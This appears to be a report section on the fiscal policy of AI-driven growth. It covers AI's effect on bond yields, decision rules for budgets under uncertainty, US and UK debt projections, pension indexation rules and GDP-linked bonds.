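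The obvious explanation, that investors lowered their hopes for growth with each new model, is hard to believe because it requires so much pessimism. With a willingness of 0.5 in the formula above, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release would have had to cut expected consumption growth by 0.049 points a year. Over 30 releases that adds up to 1.47 points, most of the roughly 2 percent a year by which American income per person has usually grown. The timing also counts against this explanation. Andrews and Farboodi find that yields fell clearly around the 17 releases after which users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, expected general AI sooner than before, but not around the 13 after which they expected it later.

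Fear of job loss fits that pattern better. If AI enriches shareholders while making other people's work less valuable, those who expect to lose out will save more, many of them in safe assets such as government bonds. In the economist Caleb Maresca's model of this effect, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces his summary.

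Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) provides some evidence for this kind of explanation. According to Andrews and Farboodi, he found that yields fell around releases of models that companies keep under their own control but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. Investors may expect downloadable models to spread the gains more widely, though other differences between the two groups of releases could also explain the result.

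Yields could also fall because people save more for other reasons. AI may make the future less predictable, leading even people who expect to gain from it to save more as a precaution. Andrews and Farboodi find little sign of this, but that finding relies on restrictive assumptions about how people save. Alternatively, the gains from AI may go mainly to the rich, who save a larger share of their income.

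Another possibility is that AI makes government debt safer. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig argue that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than spending, so investors accept a lower yield. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would lower yields by about 0.7 points if investors took full account of it. On that estimate, investors would need to raise their growth forecasts by only about 0.01 points to explain the 0.09-point fall in yields that they cite from the first version of Andrews and Farboodi's study. The price of insurance against a US government default mostly did not change around the releases, which counts against this explanation. However, that insurance does not cover inflation, which can also reduce the real value of what bondholders receive.

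It is not clear which of these explanations is right. The falls in yields are therefore good evidence that some investors take AI seriously, but not that they expect faster or slower growth.

Company spending is clearer evidence of optimism. Wachter and Wachter (2026) note in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest American technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025 and that forecasters expected roughly double that in 2026. The firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match this spending, so their managers presumably expect a boom. But managers can be wrong, and a firm may invest heavily just to avoid losing its market to a competitor.

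### How much of the range is left

Forecasts narrow the range of likely growth rates most for the next few years. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' answers, including how uncertain each economist was, they got an 80 percent chance that growth would average between 0.7 and 4.6 percent a year in 2025–29. Five years of growth in that range would leave the economy between 4 and 25 percent larger. That is a wide range for a budget, but it implies that explosive growth this decade is unlikely.

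The range is much wider for later decades. If AI progress is rapid, the economists' typical 80 percent range for growth in the late 2040s is 1 to 7 percent a year, and a few respondents expect more than 10 percent. Bond yields suggest that investors do not consider explosive growth likely within 30 years, but the yields are compatible with a one-in-ten chance of it. If Maresca is right, a finance ministry cannot take low interest rates as a sign that no boom is coming, especially one in which many workers lose income.

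## How can a government choose when the odds are unknown?

A government that does not know the odds can still compare how badly each plan would turn out in each possible future. The best choice is often a plan that changes as evidence arrives, even though in each future some other plan would have done better. Economists disagree about how to rank plans when none is best in every future.

In *Credible Planning under Uncertainty*, Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, explains that maximising welfare is logically impossible when one action is better in one state of the world, another is better in a different state, and nobody knows which state is real. A planner can only look for a reasonable way to choose. Manski thinks policy analysts usually avoid this problem by adopting strong assumptions without good evidence and calculating the best policy as if those assumptions were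 true, which he calls "incredible certitude". Economists who have worked in the US government have told him that hiding uncertainty is a permanent feature of American policymaking.

### A worked example

Suppose a finance ministry has to choose a ten-year budget without knowing whether growth will be slow or fast. The numbers in the table are invented. Each is a loss, as a percentage of GDP, compared with the best budget for the growth that occurs.

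| Budget | Loss if growth is slow | Loss if growth is fast | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-growth budget | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Slow-growth budget | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Flexible budget | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The fast-growth budget contains tax cuts and spending that the country cannot afford if growth disappoints, while the slow-growth budget contains tax rises and spending cuts that are unnecessary if growth is fast. The flexible budget starts out cautious, but a law passed in advance releases money if growth reaches a set level. It does slightly worse than the fast-growth budget when growth is fast, because the money arrives late, and slightly worse than the slow-growth budget when growth is slow, because it starts out slightly too generous.

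### The best expected result

The standard advice is to weight each loss by its probability and choose the plan with the lowest expected loss. If p is the probability of fast growth, the expected losses are:

- fast-growth budget: 6 × (1 − p)
- slow-growth budget: 3 × p
- flexible budget: 1

At even odds these come to 3, 1.5 and 1. The flexible budget has the lowest expected loss when p is between 1/3 and 5/6. The slow-growth budget is better below that range, and the fast-growth budget is better above it. The ministry therefore only needs to judge whether p lies in that range, without knowing the exact probability.

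Sometimes even that is hard. If "fast growth" means the fast regime in the St. Louis Fed's model, which the model gives a 25 percent chance, the slow-growth budget would be the better choice, with an expected loss of 0.75. A single strong quarter could raise the chance to about 37 percent and make the flexible budget better, but the expected losses of the two budgets would then differ by only about 0.1 percent of GDP. When the choice is this sensitive to the probability, the wrong budget does little harm because the expected losses are so close.

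A government that planned only for the central forecast would ignore that, in the table, overestimating growth costs twice as much as underestimating it. In a paper for the Federal Reserve's 2025 strategy review, Garga, Herbst and colleagues conclude that a central forecast may be enough when risks are balanced, but that policymakers need to weigh the risks explicitly when they are lopsided.

The expected-loss rule uses everything the ministry knows about the odds, but that may be very little. Manski quotes the statistician James Berger's warning that such an analysis can be "terrible in a practical sense" if it starts from inappropriate probabilities.

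### The best worst case and the smallest regret

In 1950 the statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing the plan whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule that needs no probabilities. The ministry has to count all losses to the country, including those no budget could prevent. Suppose slow growth leaves the country poorer by 20 percent of GDP whatever the ministry does. Total losses under slow growth are then 26 percent of GDP with the fast-growth budget, 20 percent with the slow-growth budget and 21 percent with the flexible one. Slow growth is the worst case for every budget, so the ministry chooses the slow-growth budget, which has the smallest loss in that case. It would make the same choice even if that budget wasted 15 percent of GDP under fast growth instead of 3 percent.

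Leonard Savage, another statistician, thought this too pessimistic, as Barlevy (2010) recounts in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*. In 1951 Savage suggested comparing each plan with what the planner could have achieved:

**regret = result of the best plan for the future that occurred − result of the plan chosen**

The planner finds each plan's largest regret and picks the plan where it is smallest. The losses in the table are already regrets, so the largest regrets are 6, 3 and 1, and the ministry chooses the flexible budget. Regret excludes the 20 percent because no budget could have avoided it. According to Manski, the worst-case and regret rules generally agree only in special cases, mainly when the best achievable result is the same in every future. A country can achieve much more under fast growth than under slow growth, so the choice of rule matters here.

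Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, argues for the regret rule because a plan with a small maximum regret is close to the best in every future. He also shows that the rule leads planners to diversify. Suppose the ministry had no flexible budget but could put one-third of the money at stake into the fast-growth plan and two-thirds into the slow-growth plan. If losses were proportional to these shares, it would lose 2 percent of GDP in either future, whereas the slow-growth budget alone risks losing 3 percent.

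The flexible budget does better than this mixture because it uses information that arrives later, but this depends on the release of funds working as planned. If politicians released the money early, or acted on a growth figure that statisticians later revised, the flexible budget could easily lose more than 2 percent, and the simple mixture would be the better plan.

Manski's own applications are mostly to medicine, where a planner can give different patients different treatments and learn from the results. A government can't do this with its debt ratio or pension age, because a country has only one of each. The regret rule can also fail to give a single answer. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) describes problems in which infinitely many decision rules are equally good by this standard, and all of them sometimes make the recommendation at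 random. Few ministers would want to defend a randomly chosen policy to a parliament.

In *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001), the Princeton economist Christopher Sims raises a more basic objection to worst-case rules. They violate the sure-thing principle, under which anyone who would prefer plan A to plan B whether they learned that growth was slow or fast should prefer A before finding out. People who break this principle can end up accepting a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Barlevy replies that this is partly a matter of taste. In a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, many people preferred a lottery with known odds to one with unknown odds, in a way that no single set of probabilities could explain, and Ellsberg reported that they tended to stand by their choices after thinking them over. But a government makes thousands of connected decisions with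 other people's money, so it has more reason than a private gambler to care about consistency.

### Robust control

Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted worst-case reasoning from engineering for policymakers who have a preferred economic model but do not fully trust it. In *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"* (2004), they describe the method as a game.

1. The policymaker starts with a preferred model, for example one in which productivity grows 1.5 percent a year with random ups and downs.
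2. An imaginary opponent distorts the model to do as much harm as possible. The distortions can persist and can depend on what has already happened.
3. The opponent pays a penalty for large distortions, so the distorted models stay fairly close to the preferred one.
4. The policymaker chooses the policy that does best against this opponent.

The opponent tries to make the following sum as small as possible, while the policymaker tries to make it as large as possible:

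**result of the policy + θ × size of the distortions**

The number θ (theta) measures trust in the preferred model. If it is very large, the opponent is penalized so heavily for distortions that the policymaker can almost ignore them. Hansen and Sargent's *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics* suggests setting the amount of distrust according to how easily past data could distinguish the distorted models from the preferred one. In practice, the policymaker behaves like someone who plans in the usual way but uses a deliberately slanted forecast.

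Sims objected that researchers were applying robust control to small uncertainties while making rigid assumptions about large ones. His examples came from monetary policy, where the models left out the possibility that interest rates would fall to zero and could go no lower. The Federal Reserve's rate reached almost zero seven years later. Technology raises the same problem. Past data might not easily distinguish 1.5 percent productivity growth from 1 or 2 percent, so robust control would consider those rates, but it would leave out the 18 percent growth in Korinek and Suh's model of full automation. The method is therefore better suited to ordinary forecasting errors than to a new technological era.

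### When the effect of a policy is uncertain

So far we have assumed that the ministry knows what each budget would do in each future, but often it does not know that either. William Brainard showed in *Uncertainty and the Effectiveness of Policy* (1967) that uncertainty about a policy tool's effect is a reason to use less of it.

Suppose output is about to fall 2 percent below its potential. The government believes that spending an extra 1 percent of GDP would raise output by 1 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If x is the gap to be closed, k the average effect and σ the standard deviation, and if the harm from missing the target rises with the square of the miss, then

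**best dose = x × k ÷ (k² + σ²)**

This gives 2 × 1 ÷ 1.25 = 1.6 percent of GDP, or four-fifths of what the government would spend if it were certain of the effect. Spending the full 2 percent would close the gap on average, but the result would be more variable because spending more magnifies any error about the effect.

In Brainard's model, a government that is unsure how the economy will develop should still respond fully to its best forecast. A finance ministry therefore cannot cite Brainard to justify doing little just because the growth effects of AI are hard to predict, though the model does support starting small with a tool that no government has tried, such as a new kind of tax.

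Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, summed up the principle as working out the right policy "and then do less". He called it extremely wise but admitted that it does not always hold, according to *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999). There are at least three kinds of exception:

- **The problem may last.** If policymakers do not know how persistent a shock is, they should respond more strongly than they would to one of average persistence. Barlevy explains that repeated misses do more damage than a single miss, so it pays to guard against them.
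- **The tool may be much too weak.** Suppose the effect of spending lies somewhere between 0.4 and 1.2, and the government's best guess is 1. A government that wants the best worst case divides the gap by the midpoint of the range, 0.8, and spends 2.5 percent of GDP instead of 2.
- **People may anticipate the caution.** Banque de France's *A pitfall of cautiousness* (2024) describes a central bank that responds timidly to inflation. It ends up having to do just as much as a bolder bank, with inflation further from its target. If the public takes time to understand the shock, the central bank can start cautiously but has to catch up later.

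The exception for lasting problems matters most here, because a change in the trend of productivity can last for a decade or more.

### The value of waiting

Waiting has value when a decision is hard to reverse and better information is on its way. In the budget example, suppose the odds are even and the flexible budget is not available. The ministry would choose the slow-growth budget and expect to lose 1.5 percent of GDP. It could avoid that loss by postponing the decision until it knew how fast the economy was growing, so waiting would be worthwhile if the delay cost less than 1.5 percent of GDP. If the ministry could cheaply change its budget every year, it would gain almost nothing by waiting, because it could act now and correct any mistake later.

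Waiting is less attractive when evidence arrives slowly. It might take four to six years of productivity data to raise the probability of fast growth from 25 to 90 percent. If each year of delay cost 0.3 percent of GDP, five years would cancel the whole gain from waiting.

The same trade-off applies to the technology itself. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, cites research by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman which finds that gradual adoption can be best for a technology that might cause a disaster, because it leaves time to learn about the risks. In Sytsma's own model, giving up autonomous AI agents until 2045 would be worthwhile only if the delay brought other benefits worth 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual GDP. The model assumes that developers make the agents safe, so this estimate leaves out the safety benefits that are the main reason to wait.

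Waiting can be an irreversible choice. A government that puts off training engineers and building power lines cannot get them at once when a boom begins. People who are out of work for years lose skills and contacts. A government that borrows while it waits for growth still owes the money if the growth does not come.

Popper, Lempert and Bankes observe in *Shaping the Future* (2005) that uncertainty often leads people to do nothing. A simple safeguard is to include inaction in the table as an option. Suppose that keeping the existing budget would lose 4 percent of GDP if growth were slow and 2 percent if it were fast. The flexible budget does better in both futures, so the ministry can reject inaction without estimating any probability.

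Following a formal rule sometimes leads to inaction. Barlevy shows that a policymaker who chooses the policy with the least bad worst case, and who is unsure whether a tool helps or harms, should not use it. A tiny change in the range of possible effects can switch the recommended policy from vigorous action to none. In that position, a government would do better to try the tool on a small scale first, an option the calculation leaves out.

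### Testing plans against many futures

In *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (2023), written for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Anton Korinek proposed that governments prepare for three of the scenarios he had modelled with Suh: business as usual, full automation after 20 years, and full automation after five. Which one occurs depends partly on whether there is a limit to how complex a task the human brain can handle. Machines may eventually reach such a limit, but if there is none, people can keep moving to harder work as machines take over the easier tasks. Korinek gave each scenario a probability of more than 10 percent.

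He wanted governments to test their taxes, safety nets and financial rules in each scenario and reform whatever would fail. Teams of experts would keep revising the probabilities as they followed AI's test results, investment in AI, its use by businesses, and finally productivity and wages. He suggested a small basic income that a government could enlarge if necessary. It would cost relatively little in an ordinary future, but the government would already have a way to pay everyone if wages collapsed.

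None of Korinek's three scenarios includes a slowdown in growth. Even in the most conservative one, output keeps growing along its recent path. A government that used only these scenarios would not test whether its pensions could survive a long decline in TFP growth. A government that uses scenario planning also needs a decision rule, because a reform that helps in one future may do harm in another.

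RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method called Robust Decision Making, which starts from a plan instead of a forecast and uses thousands of possible futures. Lempert, Popper and Bankes proposed it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* for deep uncertainty, where experts cannot agree on the odds or even on the right model.

1. Officials and others with a stake in the decision agree on what the plan has to achieve, what they can change and what they cannot predict.
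2. Analysts run the plan through a computer model with many combinations of assumptions.
3. An algorithm searches for the conditions that best separate the runs in which the plan fails from those in which it succeeds.
4. The group changes the plan to deal with those conditions, often by adding a warning sign to watch for and an action to take when it appears, and then repeats the test.

In a hypothetical example, a treasury tests whether a pension plan would stay solvent for 40 years. It might find that most failures occur when productivity grows less than 1 percent a year and health costs rise quickly. It might also find failures under fast growth, when income shifts from wages to profits and payroll taxes bring in less. People who expect stagnation and people who expect a boom could then agree on changes to the plan without agreeing on a forecast. Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making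 under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that relying on predictions in such cases can undermine trust and lead to worse decisions.

Sytsma's study shows how to use simulations to identify the assumptions that matter. He simulated the American economy to 2045 many times, both with AI agents that replace workers and with AI that only assists them. Compared with assistive AI, agents raised annual growth by an average of 3.8 percentage points, but the median was only 2.6 because a minority of runs produced very high growth. A statistical analysis showed that the size of the increase depended most on how much computing power it takes to run an agent and how much the economy invests in computing, both of which a ministry could monitor. But part of the result comes from the model's design, which limits growth with assistive AI to what a human workforce can support.

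A plan that fails in 10 percent of the runs does not necessarily have a 10 percent chance of failing, because the analysts did not choose the combinations of assumptions according to how likely they are.

### Who chooses the scenarios?

The policy a government chooses can depend on which futures it considers. Barlevy illustrates this with a hiker who is one mile from a straight road but has forgotten which way it is. The hiker can consider every possible position of the road and choose a route that is sure to reach it within about 6.4 miles, but economists have no complete list of what technology might do.

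Adding one extreme future to the budget example reverses the ministry's choice. Suppose that under explosive growth the fast-growth budget would lose nothing, the flexible budget would lose 8 percent of GDP and the slow-growth budget would lose 20 percent. The largest regrets for the three budgets become 6, 8 and 20 percent, so the regret rule now selects the fast-growth budget, however unlikely explosive growth may be. The economist Lars Svensson made this criticism of robust control, warning that very unlikely models can determine the policy. Barlevy answers that nobody can call a scenario unlikely without some idea of its probability. That answer is fair for the 2050s but weaker for a ten-year budget, because forecasters can give at least rough odds for the next few years.

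A government can choose with only rough odds. Manski describes a compromise in which the planner sets upper and lower limits on the probabilities and then minimises the largest expected regret within those limits. Suppose the ministry can agree only that explosive growth has at most a 5 percent chance. The largest expected regret is then 6 for the fast-growth budget, 3.85 for the slow-growth budget and 1.35 for the flexible one, which is again the best choice. With these numbers, the flexible budget is best for any upper limit below about 70 percent.

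Choosing scenarios also involves a hidden judgement about probability, since leaving a future off the list treats it as impossible. Sims recommends working backwards from a plan to the probabilities that would justify it, and asking whether anyone believes them. *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area* (Kuester and Wieland, 2005) did this with four models used at the European Central Bank. Choosing the policy with the best worst case across all four reduced expected performance only moderately, but the probabilities that would justify that policy were heavily weighted towards a single model. In the two-future budget example, the flexible budget makes sense for anyone who puts the chance of fast growth between 1/3 and 5/6. A minister who thinks the chance is one in ten should choose the slow-growth budget and defend that estimate in public, rather than drop fast growth from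 the list.

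## What would fast or slow growth do to public debt?

If annual growth in total factor productivity (TFP) were half a percentage point higher, American public debt in 30 years could be lower than official forecasts by about 40 percent of GDP. Debt would still rise, though, and most of the improvement would come from public spending growing more slowly than the rest of the economy, which Congress has rarely allowed for long.

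### The debt equation

The debt ratio is government debt held by the public divided by annual GDP. Interest raises it and economic growth lowers it. It also depends on the primary deficit, which is government spending other than interest, minus revenue. As a formula:

**new debt ratio = old debt ratio × (1 + interest rate) ÷ (1 + growth rate) + primary deficit**

In 2026, US public debt is 101 percent of GDP. Suppose that the primary deficit stays at 2 percent of GDP and the government pays a real interest rate of 1.8 percent. If the economy grows 2.3 percent in the first year, the existing debt falls from 101 to 100.5 percent of GDP, and new borrowing raises the total to 102.5 percent. The table shows this calculation repeated for 30 years.

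| Growth, percent a year | Real interest rate, percent | Debt after 30 years, percent of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.8 | 182 |
| 1.8 | 1.8 | 161 |
| 2.3 | 1.8 | 143 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 161 |
| 3.0 | 1.8 | 122 |

When growth and the interest rate are equal, their effects on debt cancel out, and debt rises by 2 points a year. An extra half point of growth leaves debt 18 points lower by the end, and half a point less leaves it 21 points higher. But the reduction disappears if the interest rate rises as much as growth does.

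The last row is close to the 3.0 percent annual growth that the Trump administration expects, according to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI). Bessent has said that such growth would be enough to deal with the debt, but on these assumptions it would not be, even if interest rates did not rise. Keeping debt at 101 percent of GDP would take growth of about 3.9 percent every year.

The example holds the primary deficit at 2 percent of GDP however fast the economy grows. In official projections, the primary deficit changes with growth, and that change affects debt more than anything else in the equation.

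### The official projections

CBO (2026) projects that debt will reach 120 percent of GDP in 2036, well above the previous record of 106 percent in 1946, and 175 percent by 2056. This baseline already includes a small boost from AI, which raises output in 2036 by 1 percent, according to Fortune (2026).

The baseline ends higher than the 161 percent in the example mainly because of interest rates. Auerbach and Gale (2026), in *An update on the federal budget outlook*, point out that the average interest rate on the debt exceeds the growth rate by 2031 and that the gap keeps widening. In the debt equation, an average gap of only about 0.3 percentage points explains most of the difference in debt. Interest payments rise from 3.2 percent of GDP in 2025 to 6.9 percent in 2056.

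CBO must assume that current law will not change, so its projections let temporary tax cuts expire on schedule. Auerbach and Gale estimate that debt would reach 211 percent of GDP in 2056 if Congress made those cuts permanent and spent enough to maintain government services. They calculate that bringing debt back to 99 percent of GDP by then would require permanent tax increases or spending cuts worth 2.33 percent of GDP, starting in 2027. That is about $707 billion in today's economy, or 27 percent of income tax revenue.

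CBO regularly tests how much its debt projection depends on growth. Its report *The Long-Term Budget Outlook Under Alternative Scenarios* (2025) compares that year's baseline with eight alternatives, including TFP growth half a percentage point a year faster or slower than expected. In the baseline, debt rises from 100 percent of GDP to 156 percent in 2055. In the 2023 edition, debt in 2053 was 181 percent of GDP in the baseline, 137 percent with faster TFP growth and 228 percent with slower growth.

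These effects are more than twice as large as those in the example, even though CBO expects interest rates to move with growth. In the slow-growth case of the 2024 edition, output is 14 percent lower after 30 years and interest rates are half a percentage point lower, according to the American Action Forum's summary. By the debt equation alone, the lower interest rates would offset most of the damage from slower growth. But debt still reaches 211 percent of GDP, because government spending does not shrink with the economy.

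### Where the gain from faster growth comes from

Dynan and colleagues applied CBO's 2025 test to its 2026 baseline. In their first scenario, AI raises TFP growth by half a percentage point a year more than CBO assumes, and everyone's income rises in proportion. GDP is 5 percent higher after ten years and 16 percent higher after 30. Debt in 2056 is about 136 percent of GDP instead of 175, which offsets roughly half of the projected rise.

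Of the 39 points, 30 come from lower spending relative to GDP, 2 from higher revenue and 7 from the combined effect of higher GDP and higher interest rates on existing debt. The combined effect is small because CBO expects interest rates to rise by about as much as TFP growth does. If interest rates did not rise, debt would be a further 12 points lower. Adding those 12 points to the 7 gives about the same total as the 18 points in the simple example.

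Revenue mostly grows in line with GDP, so faster growth does little to raise it as a share of GDP. Income tax thresholds rise only with prices, if at all, so higher pay pushes people into higher tax bands. After three decades, this brings in only an extra 0.14 percent of GDP a year.

Spending lags behind GDP for several reasons, and some of them are only forecasting conventions:

- **Pensions.** Existing retirees' benefits follow prices, not wages.
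- **Health care.** In its alternative scenarios, CBO leaves Medicare spending unchanged for the first ten years, whatever happens to growth. Fewer people also qualify for Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, when incomes rise.
- **Discretionary spending.** These are the budgets that Congress sets each year, for things like defence, research and transport. CBO's test assumes that faster growth would not raise them at all. Dynan and colleagues found this unconvincing and let them grow with GDP after a transition in the second decade. Even so, they fall from 6.1 percent of GDP in 2025 to 4.5 percent in 2056.

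Small annual savings are enough to produce the 30 points. They would add up to about that much if spending fell a little further behind GDP each year, until the gap reached 2 percent of GDP in the thirtieth year.

Dynan and colleagues call the improvement "at least partly illusory" because Congress would have to let retirees fall further behind workers, and let the armed forces and public laboratories compete for staff on budgets growing more slowly than private-sector pay. Congress has not usually allowed spending and revenue to drift in this way. Revenue and non-defence discretionary spending have shown no trend relative to GDP over the past six decades, and defence spending has shown none over the past three. If Congress restored all spending and revenue to their baseline shares of GDP, only the last 7 points of the improvement would remain, and debt would reach about 168 percent of GDP.

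That is probably too pessimistic, because the saving on pensions is written into law and will happen unless Congress votes to stop it. Only the saving on discretionary budgets depends on Congress voting for it year after year. But it would not be unusual for Congress to extend tax cuts and maintain services, and the 36 points that Auerbach and Gale add for those two choices would cancel nearly all of the 39-point gain.

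When growth is slow, the same rules raise debt. Existing pensions keep their purchasing power while the economy grows less than expected, so spending rises relative to GDP. A growth shortfall is also likely to add more to debt than an equally large growth surprise on the upside would remove. Congress can give away the extra revenue in one popular vote, but it can only make up a loss by cutting benefits or raising taxes.

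### If AI causes the growth

An AI boom might help the budget less than an ordinary one. Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, first estimate the effect of a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity with no unusual features. It would cut the annual deficit, including interest, from roughly 6 percent of GDP to 2 percent within ten years. They then add five effects that could take back more than half of the gain:

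- Better medicine lets people live longer and draw pensions and Medicare for more years.
- People who lose their jobs claim income support.
- Income moves from wages to profits, which the government taxes more lightly.
- Interest rates rise.
- An arms race in AI raises defence spending.

Higher interest rates would accompany most booms, not just one driven by AI. The defence effect could happen without a boom, since governments may compete over military AI even if it does little for the rest of the economy. The effect of longer lives would probably keep growing after the ten years that Harris and colleagues model, because someone saved by a new treatment at 65 might collect a pension for another 20 years.

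CBO expects a deficit of 6.7 percent of GDP in 2036, so losing half of the gain would leave a deficit of a little over 4 percent. If GDP were growing 4 percent a year before adjusting for inflation, a deficit of that size would just about keep debt from rising much above its present share of GDP. The remaining gain would not pay for tax cuts or new programmes. Harris and colleagues find that GDP growth matters far more than any other variable, so uncertainty about how much growth AI will bring carries over almost directly to the deficit.

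The Budget Lab at Yale University reached a similar conclusion with a simpler model, using growth forecasts from a survey of economists and technologists. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) reported that in the most optimistic scenario, productivity grows quickly without mass unemployment and debt levels off as a share of GDP. The improvement is smaller if many people lose their jobs and the government supports them. Fortune (2026) reported that debt ends up above today's level in both cases unless the government also holds spending steady.

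All of these studies start from a country that is already borrowing heavily. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, recommends planning for a small primary surplus and treating any growth from AI as a bonus. This fits the debt equation, in which the debt ratio rises even with a balanced primary budget once the interest rate is higher than the growth rate.

### The British recovery that kept failing to appear

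Britain has already budgeted for a productivity recovery. For years, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the independent body that has produced the government's forecasts since 2010, predicted that productivity growth would return towards its pace before the financial crisis. This was reasonable at first, because growth had been steady for decades and the crisis looked temporary. But productivity kept falling short of the forecasts, and the OBR kept postponing the recovery it predicted.

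The Resolution Foundation, a British research group, describes how the OBR gradually abandoned the old trend. The largest cut came in November 2017, when the OBR lowered its productivity growth forecast for the final year by 0.6 percentage points and began to give more weight to what had happened since the crisis.

The OBR cut the forecast again in November 2025, by 0.3 percentage points. It said the expected rebounds from the pandemic and the energy crisis had "not materialised" (BBC, *UK growth forecasts lowered from next year*, 2025). The new forecast still includes a modest recovery, with trend productivity growth rising from 0.7 percent in 2026 to 1.0 percent in 2030 (Moore, *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast*).

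If growth is 0.3 points lower for five years, GDP ends up about 1.5 percent smaller. The British government takes about 38 percent of GDP in tax, so it would then lose revenue worth nearly 0.6 percent of GDP a year, or about £20 billion. Ruth Gregory of Capital Economics estimated that a cut of only 0.2 points could take about £20 billion from the government's headroom, the margin by which it expects to meet its own borrowing rule. By her estimate, a cut of 0.3 points would cost about £30 billion.

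Yet in November 2025 the OBR forecast £16 billion more tax revenue in 2029–30 than it had in March, before counting any new policies. Wages and prices were rising faster than it had expected, and the government had frozen the thresholds for higher tax rates, so inflation pushed more of people's pay into those bands. This more than made up for the revenue lost to weak productivity. But inflation also raised the government's costs, and forecast spending rose by £22 billion, partly because of debt interest and welfare. Forecast borrowing therefore rose by £6 billion.

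The productivity forecast was therefore not the only reason for the £26 billion of tax rises in that budget. About £11 billion paid for additional spending, mostly on welfare. Much of the rest went towards raising the government's headroom to £22 billion, after it had fallen from £10 billion to £4 billion. Even that headroom is small compared with the usual error in the OBR's forecasts of borrowing four years ahead, where the median difference from the actual figure is £54 billion.

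Britain's revised count of hours worked raises its measured productivity growth but does not help the budget, because the same output from fewer hours brings in no extra tax.

Errors of 0.2 or 0.3 points did little harm individually, but they added up because every forecast assumed that growth would return to normal. As a result, governments made spending plans that they later had to pay for with borrowing or higher taxes. CBO's reliance on a 25-year average could produce a similar run of errors in a lasting slowdown. In a lasting boom, the Treasury would keep receiving more money than it expected.

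### Pensions that follow growth

A government can rely less on forecasts by writing rules that respond to growth as it happens. These rules matter most for pensions, which are large commitments that last for decades.

Sweden redesigned its public pensions in the 1990s with this in mind. The pension agency credits each worker's contributions to an account that exists only on paper and increases the balance every year in line with average earnings. When the worker retires, the agency converts the balance into a pension, paying less per year if people of that age are expected to live longer. The pension then rises each year by the growth in average earnings minus 1.6 percentage points, a deduction made in exchange for a higher starting pension.

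The next table compares this rule with two others. It shows what a pension is worth relative to average wages after 20 years of retirement, if it starts at 100.

| How the pension rises after retirement | Real wages grow 1% a year | Real wages grow 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| With prices (United States) | 82 | 55 |
| With wages, minus 1.6 points (Sweden) | 73 | 73 |
| With wages | 100 | 100 |

American pensions cost less relative to wages when growth is fast and more when it is slow, so the government bears the risk of slow growth. In Sweden, stagnation does not raise the cost of pensions relative to wages, but the government gives up the savings from fast growth that account for part of Dynan and colleagues' 39 points. Retired people bear the risk instead. If real wages grow only 1 percent a year, a Swedish pension loses about 11 percent of its purchasing power over 20 years.

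Sweden also has an automatic brake for shocks that the ordinary rule does not cover, such as a fall in the number of workers. Every year the agency compares what the system owes with its assets, which are the value of expected contributions and a reserve fund. If the assets are too small, pensions and account balances grow more slowly until the assets match what the system owes. The brake first took effect in 2010, after the financial crisis, and pensions fell in cash terms in 2010, 2011 and 2014.

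Before the brake first cut pensions, parliament changed the calculation to spread the reserve fund's losses over three years, and the government reduced taxes on pensioners. But the brake stayed in place, and the system returned to balance without a new pension reform. The brake might work less well in an AI boom that moved income from wages to profits, because contributions would fall and the brake could cut pensions even as the country got richer.

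Some rules make the problem worse by raising spending faster than wages when the government can least afford it. Under Britain's triple lock, the state pension rises each year by the highest of earnings growth, inflation and 2.5 percent. In a stagnant economy with wages growing 1.5 percent and prices 1 percent, pensions would rise 2.5 percent a year, one percentage point faster than wages.

Another proposal, part of one plan from a 2001 presidential commission, would link new retirees' starting pensions in the United States to prices instead of wages. After 40 years, a new pension would be 67 percent of what current law provides if real wages had grown 1 percent a year, but only 31 percent if they had grown 3 percent. The reform would therefore save the most money if wages grew fast, when the government would need the savings least, and it would leave pensioners far behind everyone else.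 The Swedish rule is a better protection against stagnation.

### Bonds linked to GDP

A government could also issue bonds that pay more when GDP grows quickly and less when it grows slowly. The economist Robert Shiller has argued for such bonds since the 1990s. If all American public debt paid a real interest rate equal to the growth rate, debt in the first example would reach 161 percent of GDP after 30 years whether growth was 1.3, 1.8 or 2.3 percent.

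The protection is worth having only if it is cheap. Investors would probably want compensation for taking on the risk of slow growth and for holding an unfamiliar bond that might be hard to sell. If they demanded an extra half a percentage point a year, debt would reach about 181 percent of GDP in all three cases, which is almost exactly the result the government wanted to insure against. An extra 0.1 points would be a more reasonable price, and debt would reach 165 percent.

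If CBO is right that interest rates move with growth, ordinary bonds already provide some of the same protection as GDP-linked bonds, because the government refinances old debt at the new rate. GDP-linked bonds would help most if growth slowed but interest rates stayed high, for instance because investors worried about the debt.

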